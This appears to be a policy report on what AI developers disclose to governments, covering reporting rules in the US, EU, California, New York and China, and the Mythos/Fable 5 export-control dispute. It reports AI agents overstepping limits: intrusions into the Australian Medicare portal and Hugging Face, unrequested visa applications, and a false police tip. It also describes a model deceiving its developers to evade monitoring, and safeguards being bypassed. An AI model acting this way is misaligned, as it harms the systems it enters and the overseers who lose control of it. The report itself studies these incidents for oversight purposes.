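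Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, helped write the rule for what Smyth could include. Information had to help readers understand the project or be of real use to American scientists. It also had to be fairly harmless. It met this test if competent scientists already knew it, if it had no real bearing on making bombs, or if a small group in a good university laboratory could discover it within a year. It also passed if scientists could work it out from existing knowledge once they knew the project had succeeded. Tolman thus treated the project's success as public knowledge, as Wiener did, and considered what else it revealed.

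The report described methods of separating uranium-235 and producing plutonium in reactors, but left out implosion and most of the chemistry and metallurgy. The Soviet government had it translated quickly and printed about 30,000 copies in early 1946. Soviet scientists learned from it which methods the Americans had tried and that several had worked, so they could more easily choose where to spend scarce money and materials.

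The spies Fuchs and Hall had already supplied far more about the bomb's design, so nobody can measure how much time the Smyth Report saved the Soviets. But any engineer could read the report, while only a few people in the Soviet programme could see the spies' material. The first printing also mentioned that fission products could poison a reactor by absorbing neutrons, which can stop the reaction. The Army drew attention to that sentence by cutting it from the next edition, and the Russian translators put it back.

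Tolman's rule still suits a developer deciding what to publish about a model, except that the developer should ask what its best-equipped rival could find out in a year. A university laboratory is no longer a good measure of what rivals can do.

### When to reveal a weapon

A weapon cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it. But once the rival knows, it may build a defence or change its plans, and the weapon may lose its value. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that the choice depends largely on how well the rival could respond and how unique the capability is. A government loses little by revealing a weapon that the rival can't counter or that the government could replace, and much more by revealing a unique weapon that would stop working once the rival understood it.

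Green and Long contrast two American choices late in the Cold War. In the 1980s the US Navy said publicly that in a war its submarines would hunt Soviet missile submarines, even close to Soviet shores. Soviet leaders could take the threat into account in peacetime, but building quieter submarines took them years and a great deal of money. The United States hid Canopy Wing, a programme for disrupting the Soviet high command's communications. It depended on weaknesses that Soviet engineers could try to repair once they knew of them, and they got that chance after an American soldier, James Hall, sold documents about the programme to East Germany.

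As with the submarines, no defence could make the atomic bomb useless, so the Soviet Union could respond only by building its own. Franck and his colleagues had wanted to delay revealing the bomb for this reason, but a secret bomb could not have deterred anyone after the war.

An AI model that finds software flaws has both kinds of value. Each flaw must be kept secret, like Canopy Wing, because a rival that learns of it can repair it. The model's ability to keep finding new flaws is more like the submarine force, and a government might reveal it to deter an attack. But a rival could not copy an American submarine by being told about it, whereas AI developers have caught up with one another within months. A government that reveals such a model as a deterrent must therefore expect its rival to have a similar one soon.

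### Locks on nuclear weapons

Some knowledge makes a rival safer without making it much stronger. One example is how to build a permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, partly because it feared that a soldier or an allied government might use a weapon without the president's approval.

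An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been just as deadly for Americans, so American officials wanted Moscow to have locks on its nuclear weapons too. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the devices in a public speech in December 1962. The United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The paper explains that this was possible because both sides gained from preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

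The effect of the sharing is much less well documented than the decision to share. The Soviet Union did adopt locks and other controls on its nuclear weapons, but it might have done so without American help, because it had its own reasons to keep the weapons from disobedient officers. Bucknall and colleagues show that the sharing was feasible, but give no evidence that it prevented a launch.

The locks became harder to share as they improved, because later versions were built deep into the warhead and explaining them could reveal how it worked. A safety device is therefore easiest to share when it is separate from the thing it makes safe. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but did not give it these locks.

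### AI safety research that rivals could share

Many AI safety methods are built into the model, and the most common objection to sharing them with a rival is that they can also make its models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was a safety technique that also made models far more useful. Safety methods can help a rival even if they leave a model's abilities unchanged, because a company that can control a powerful model can start using it sooner.

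Bucknall and colleagues reply that the risk of cooperating with a rival depends on the area of research. For each of four areas, they ask whether cooperation would advance AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors see a data centre's security; a rival builds in a way to fake compliance |
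| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend the standards to suit their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A rival uses it to build stronger models or tampers with it |
| Evaluation | Joint tests for dangerous abilities | Test methods reveal how to get more out of a model; cyber or weapons tests reveal national secrets |

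They conclude that verification and protocols are the most suitable to share with rivals. Verification mostly confirms claims about a system, so it need not reveal ways to improve the system, and protocols mostly record what all parties already know. Evaluation is riskier because testers try to draw out a model's best performance, which can reveal ways to improve it. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products.

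This is a good reply to the claim that rivals can share nothing. It is less reassuring about the methods that might matter most, such as ways of stopping a model from deceiving its developers, because these are neither common knowledge nor easy to separate from the training process. Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to measure the benefits of cooperation, so a low risk in their analysis is not by itself a reason to cooperate.

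For the harder methods, a holder needs to weigh how much sharing would improve the rival's models against how much damage an uncontrolled model in the rival's hands could do abroad. If the rival would soon discover the method anyway, sharing it does little harm and brings the safety benefit sooner. But sharing could make things worse if the method would let the rival deploy a much stronger model that it now considers too dangerous to use.

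### The channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have started by agreeing to report AI incidents to each other, which reveals less than sharing methods would. Their governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for the incident reports and to hold a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

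*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' slightly different descriptions of the agreement. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council used the term AI and gave the date as "in November". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to reveal.

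When VOA published *US, China plan AI incident channel*, before the November round, the channel had no published rules or known staff, and experts differed on what would trigger its use. The analyst Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both leaders should hear quickly about an incident involving nuclear command systems. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

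OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal suggests what a rival would need to be told after a similar incident. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese hospital's network, the Chinese government would need to know which systems it had touched, whether it was still running, how to shut it out and that nobody had ordered the intrusion, but not how the company had trained the model.

Beijing might not believe Washington if it said that an attack by an AI agent was an accident. A government could lie about a deliberate attack, and the logs that would show whether it was deliberate might also reveal how the agent got in. A channel that both sides regularly use for small incidents would help, because each could check the other's earlier reports against its own records. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise urge Washington and Beijing to start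 talking regularly before a crisis.

The channel also depends on what companies tell their governments, and Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents. If a company waited as long to report an intrusion into a Chinese hospital as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, Washington would have nothing to pass on, and Beijing might find the agent first and assume it was under attack.

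### Weights and copied answers

American policy on methods and models is much more restrictive. Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The June 2026 order restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models for 18 days.

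A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing anything. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed in 2026 that Chinese laboratories had done this on an industrial scale, gaining access by deception, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3.

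Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, makes every answer to a customer a small disclosure to rivals. A company can keep its weights secret, but it earns its money by selling answers. It can watch for suspicious accounts, limit what it shows of a model's reasoning, or release a new model only to trusted partners. Each of these measures also makes the product less useful to honest customers or shuts some of them out.

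Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12–18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to 4–6 months. The forum's members have a commercial interest in that explanation, and Chinese developers have also improved their own research. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar trend in cyber abilities, with the gap between closed models and those with downloadable weights falling from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. This supports the claim that the lead has shrunk but does not show how much distillation contributed.

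No company can prevent copying on its own. If several companies have comparable models, a rival needs access to only one of them, so each additional company makes copying more likely, just as each additional developer makes it more likely that someone publishes a dangerous technique. Companies could help one another by sharing signs of a copying campaign, such as account details and network addresses. But Meserole testified that the forum's members had not discussed how to counter distillation, because they feared breaking antitrust law, which forbids some kinds of cooperation between competitors.

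A bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect such sharing when companies do it in good faith and only to address listed security risks. It would also let them agree to delay a model if they notified the Justice Department first. The Just Security article, written by people who helped to shape the bill, supports it and argues that these conditions would prevent abuse. But a joint delay can keep prices high and competitors out, so the department would have to judge whether the danger was real.

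Copying also strengthens the case for sharing safety knowledge. Just Security warns that a model's safeguards do not reliably pass to a distilled copy, and users can cheaply remove any that do. A Chinese laboratory may therefore obtain a dangerous ability without the protections its American developer spent months building. If the United States can delay copying by only a few months, it has reason to spend that time telling Chinese developers which abilities to test for and which safeguards have failed, much as it once wanted Soviet weapons to have locks.

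## What are AI developers required or asked to report to governments?

The US government can warn China or an ally about an AI incident only if it knows about it. No US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about security incidents or dangerous capabilities, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* noted in November 2026. The federal government briefly had such a rule and now relies on requests. California and the European Union have binding rules, and New York's take effect in January 2027.

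### The federal duty of 2023

President Joe Biden created the first federal reporting duty in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The order, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". These were large general models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or deceiving the people supervising them. The definition included models whose makers had added safeguards.

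Until Commerce wrote a more precise definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report on three subjects:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those
- the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself

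Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and power.

The order covered capability level, safeguards and plans, but did not require developers to hand over the weights. Because it covered planned training, officials could learn of a model before it existed. Its main weakness was that the threshold measured how much computing a company had used rather than what the model could do, so a developer could stay under it by distilling a stronger model.

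The Commerce Department collected some reports in early 2024 and proposed a rule that September to require them quarterly, but never finalized it. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He could end the reporting requirement on his own because Congress had not written it into law.

CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers outlasted the order. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the centre access to major new models before and after release.

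### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The Trump administration took up the subject again after Mythos Preview and similar models appeared. An early draft of its executive order would have made review mandatory, and a later one asked for 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The version Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is voluntary and asks for at most 30 days.

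Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model passes the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still under development. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn exactly why its model qualified.

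The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. For Mythos Preview, this period would have come before Anthropic showed the model to its Project Glasswing partners, not just before a public launch. The government also helps choose the partners. The order says that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

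The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to confirm software flaws, decide which are most urgent and help distribute fixes. This gives developers somewhere to report flaws their models find, but reporting is again voluntary.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or that hides its reasoning from its developers, would not qualify on those grounds. It also gives developers little protection. It mentions confidentiality, intellectual property and limits on use, but states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A company that suspected the NSA of using its model for spying would have to rely on any separate agreement between them.

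Some lawyers and analysts doubt that the arrangement is really voluntary. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that refusing could expose a company to national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's say over partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the label.

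### The unpublished framework

The order left the details to a framework that the agencies would design with developers. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). According to CBS News, the White House still had not released it on 10 September. It was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner's list of unanswered questions included which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

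The secrecy is partly defensible. Publishing a benchmark would reveal to rivals which abilities worry the United States most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish the rules. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that review before release is reasonable and points to export controls as a precedent. For decades, those controls have used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, so that companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

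The secrecy also favours some developers over others. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small laboratory planning to publish its model's weights has the most reason to ask for a review first, because it cannot take them back, but it may not know what the review involves.

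### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised outside auditors, internal controls to track what their models can do, and an independent committee to supervise the teams doing the checking. In early December the White House said the companies would have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026 and that the committee would meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*.

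The accord asks companies to find and fix safety problems, but Delo notes that it does not ask them to notify regulators. An auditor could therefore find that an unreleased model is dangerous and report it to the committee, and the company would fully satisfy the accord even if no government official heard about it.

The administration soon asked for more disclosure. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, Jay Clayton's new task force, said that companies have a national security obligation to disclose such incidents and repair the harm. Aydogan (2026) also reports, in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

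This statement probably did not create a legal duty. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter proposes to examine whether laboratories should be legally required to report breaches, which would be unnecessary if they already were. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* also reports that Clayton explained on 17 October why the force was considering mandatory reporting. The force's recommendations are due 120 days after it was set up, around the start of February 2027.

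The clearest federal text on incidents is a set of ten voluntary practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published on 16 October. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator had set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas the computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident. If an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, that does not count as a control incident.

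This definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, and the practices also cover near-misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, analyze the cause, and strengthen controls before running the system again. Companies can share what they learn with the three agencies. Hoefer adds that they might not want to, because a candid report of what engineers knew and when would be very useful to a prosecutor or someone suing the company.

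The administration seems to have taken that worry seriously. At a White House meeting on 12 November, officials advised agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that they would report more. Five weeks earlier, the federal position had relied on unspecified consequences for not reporting rather than incentives to report. The reporting protocols were still unfinished, and an official told Bloomberg that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the reporting process, was working on it with the companies.

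### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It adds duties for "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

The law requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

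- someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

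The first three require that harm has already happened. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that California officials said the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold. The harm requirement helps explain why, since nobody was hurt. Under the federal agencies' broader definition, which is voluntary while California's is binding, an agent that breaks out of its test and attacks a company on its own initiative is clearly a control incident.

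SB 53 goes further on models that the public never sees. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to the office. Laws rarely make companies report on a model that they have no plans to release and that has not harmed anyone. But the office receives only summaries of assessments the company has made, and SB 53 gives it no power to test the models.

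Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, it must also send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't.

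New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, a much shorter deadline than California's. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

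The state reporting duties may not last. A pending federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from requiring developers to report incidents, although one of its sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most demanding rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs well ahead, this notice can arrive before training finishes. Providers must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

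The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes these general duties specific for companies that sign it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the act.

Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory sends the AI Office two main documents. The first is its framework, which explains how it assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable. The company must send this within five business days of adopting it. The second is a report on each model, due by the time the company puts the model on the EU market. It describes the model's abilities, how it was built, the results of the risk assessment and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The office can receive this report as late as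 launch day, with no time to study it before release. In some cases a company can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one.

For incidents, the deadline depends on the harm. It runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
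| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then updates the office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These categories are wider than California's because a serious breach counts even if nobody is injured. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation of what went wrong.

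Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, far more than California or New York can impose for one violation. Officials must protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

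### Britain and China

Britain has no law requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities or AI incidents, so the AI Security Institute had no legal right to the models that the White House asked companies to withhold in September.

China has binding rules, but they mostly concern services offered to the public and ordinary cyber incidents. Under measures from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. The measures exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. Since November 2025, operators of computer networks have also had to report significant cyber incidents, usually within four hours. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese network, the damage could trigger that rule, but the model's capabilities alone would not.

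Chinese authorities have other ways of learning about AI models' capabilities. Delo reports that the government has sent officials into laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. But several agencies share the oversight, some lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

### The rules side by side

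| Rule | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training or planning a model above 10^26 operations | Commerce Department | Continuing reports | Protected by the Defense Production Act | Fine or prison under that act for wilful refusal |
| CAISI agreements | A major new model | CAISI | No legal deadline | By agreement | None |
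| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Federal agencies | Access for up to 30 days before release to partners | Promised, details unpublished | None |
| White House accord | No duty to notify the government | Auditors and an independent committee | Auditors by end of 2026 | No rule known | None |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | An incident involving a company's model | Federal government | Immediately | Still undecided | None named |
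| SB 53, incidents | One of four critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Exempt from public records law | Up to $1 million, large developers only |
| SB 53, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Same office | Usually every three months | Same | Same |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A critical safety incident | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
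| EU AI Act, notification | Training above 10^25 operations | European Commission | 2 weeks | Officials must protect trade secrets | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU code, model report | Release on the EU market | AI Office | By release | Same | Fines under the act |
| EU code, incidents | A serious incident | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 to 15 days | Same | Fines under the act |

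### What the rules miss

Suppose again a developer finds that an unreleased model can discover serious flaws in widely used software. The developer uses the model internally and has no plans to release it, and nothing has gone wrong. Executive Order 14110 would have required it to report the test results to the Commerce Department. No federal rule now requires it to tell anyone. It could ask the NSA for a decision under Executive Order 14409, but the 30 days of access are tied to a planned release, so they may never apply to a model that stays inside the company.

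California might hear of the model through the next summary of internal risks, which could be almost three months away. It is less clear whether the EU's rules cover the model. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the market, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. If the model writes code for the company's next product, lawyers could argue about whether that use is essential. These rules are weakest in the situation that employees described to Axios in November, when they said that unreleased models had become hard to control.

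Most binding rules are also much better at getting incidents reported than capabilities. An incident is easier to define, and a company that has just caused one has less room to argue that there is nothing to report. But by then the harm may have happened. Even the incident rules have a poor record so far. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that were attacked and voluntary announcements by developers, although several jurisdictions already required reports.

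The deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so a short deadline is of little use unless the company also has a duty to look for incidents. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company did not notice until late September. It told the police in early October, more than two months after the tip, and could still have met a 15-day deadline.

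These laws also generally don't require a developer to notify the owner of a system its model has entered. Even if OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to California within 15 days, Australia might still not have been notified. The Super Intelligence Force's demand that companies repair the harm comes closest to such a requirement, since that is hard to do without contacting the victim.

Legislatures receive the least information. California's will get combined figures once a year, and the Office of Emergency Services may choose to send it individual incident reports. Neither federal executive order requires anyone to report to Congress. The intelligence committees may learn about the NSA's model tests through their ordinary oversight of the agency, but other members have no such route. A pending bill would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and committees of serious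 incidents, but on 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which proposals could pass.

In November a bipartisan group of House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to investigate incidents through members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Congress has a legal right to hear about a secret weapons programme 30 days before it starts, but it still relies on personal contacts to learn about a dangerous AI model.

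## What have AI developers told governments, and what did governments do with it?

In 2026, AI developers told governments a good deal that no law required them to report. Much of what is known about these disclosures comes from the developers themselves or from anonymous officials. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

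### Who heard about Mythos Preview

The public first learned of Mythos by accident. About two weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, a misconfigured website exposed a draft blog post about its risks, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic seems to have had the model since February. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, which is critical of the company, cites a later post in which Amodei said Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June.

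Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed CAISI, CISA and other senior US officials before the announcement. (Platformer's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) An unnamed company official said in Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) that involving the government early "was a priority from the start". Both accounts come from Anthropic, and neither gives a date, so officials may have had weeks to prepare or only a few days. Anthropic also briefed the British government, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. It offered to help American officials evaluate the model, but Platformer could not tell whether they accepted.

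Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but published a 244-page model card describing its abilities and test results. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published a model card for a model it was not selling. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic did not intend to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped to release models of similar strength once it had better safeguards.

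Access to the model went mainly to companies. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. A bank and several of Anthropic's competitors could therefore use the model before most governments could. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

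### What Congress and the intelligence agencies learned

After the announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, Anthropic on Mythos Preview and OpenAI on GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it was releasing to different users in stages. Anews, relaying a report by Axios, describes the sessions as among the first briefings that lawmakers had received from the two companies on the cyber threats their new models pose. An anonymous committee aide supplied the details. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, commented on the record only to praise "productive partnerships" between industry and government. Both companies briefed staff, whom presidents usually exclude when they tell eight congressional leaders about a covert action.

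Two sources describe tests of Mythos on the US government's classified systems but disagree about the results. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, said the tool had needed only hours to break into nearly all of the government's classified systems. Warner said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. An anonymous official later told AP that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing. The official said the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

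Warner gave his name but was repeating what someone else had told him. The unnamed official seemed to know more about the tests but could not be held to the account. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. Both sources support the narrower, safer claim that the model quickly found flaws in systems the government had tried hard to secure. Even this would have given the agencies strong reason to repair those systems and worry about who else could use such a model.

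### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 was for a small number of Glasswing partners and had fewer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

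Three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of its kind of American export-control powers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

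The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic said that weaker models, including one with freely downloadable weights, could find the same flaws. It objected that recalling a product over such a narrow failure would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard were applied to every company. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

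More than 100 security experts also asked the government to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led their open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, SC Media reports. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that taking them away would hurt defenders while America's adversaries advanced.

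The government had some reason for alarm. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and Fable 5 was the same model with stronger safeguards. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release of such abilities, and a week later it released Fable 5. An official who remembered the 2 June statement would naturally take a report of failing safeguards seriously.

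The order was still a poor response to that report. It treated British government testers the same as hostile hackers, and the government at first gave Anthropic its evidence only verbally. If officials had shown the company the Amazon report and given it a few days to reply, they could have learned, before cutting anyone off, whether weaker models did the same.

On 26 June the government eased the order by letting more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic also says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

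The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to security commitments Anthropic had made. The company promised government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to test them. It also promised to tell officials about significant ways around its safeguards and to share its reports on attackers before publishing them. After the dispute, the government therefore had a broader promise of disclosure, but the promise was voluntary.

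### A request to OpenAI

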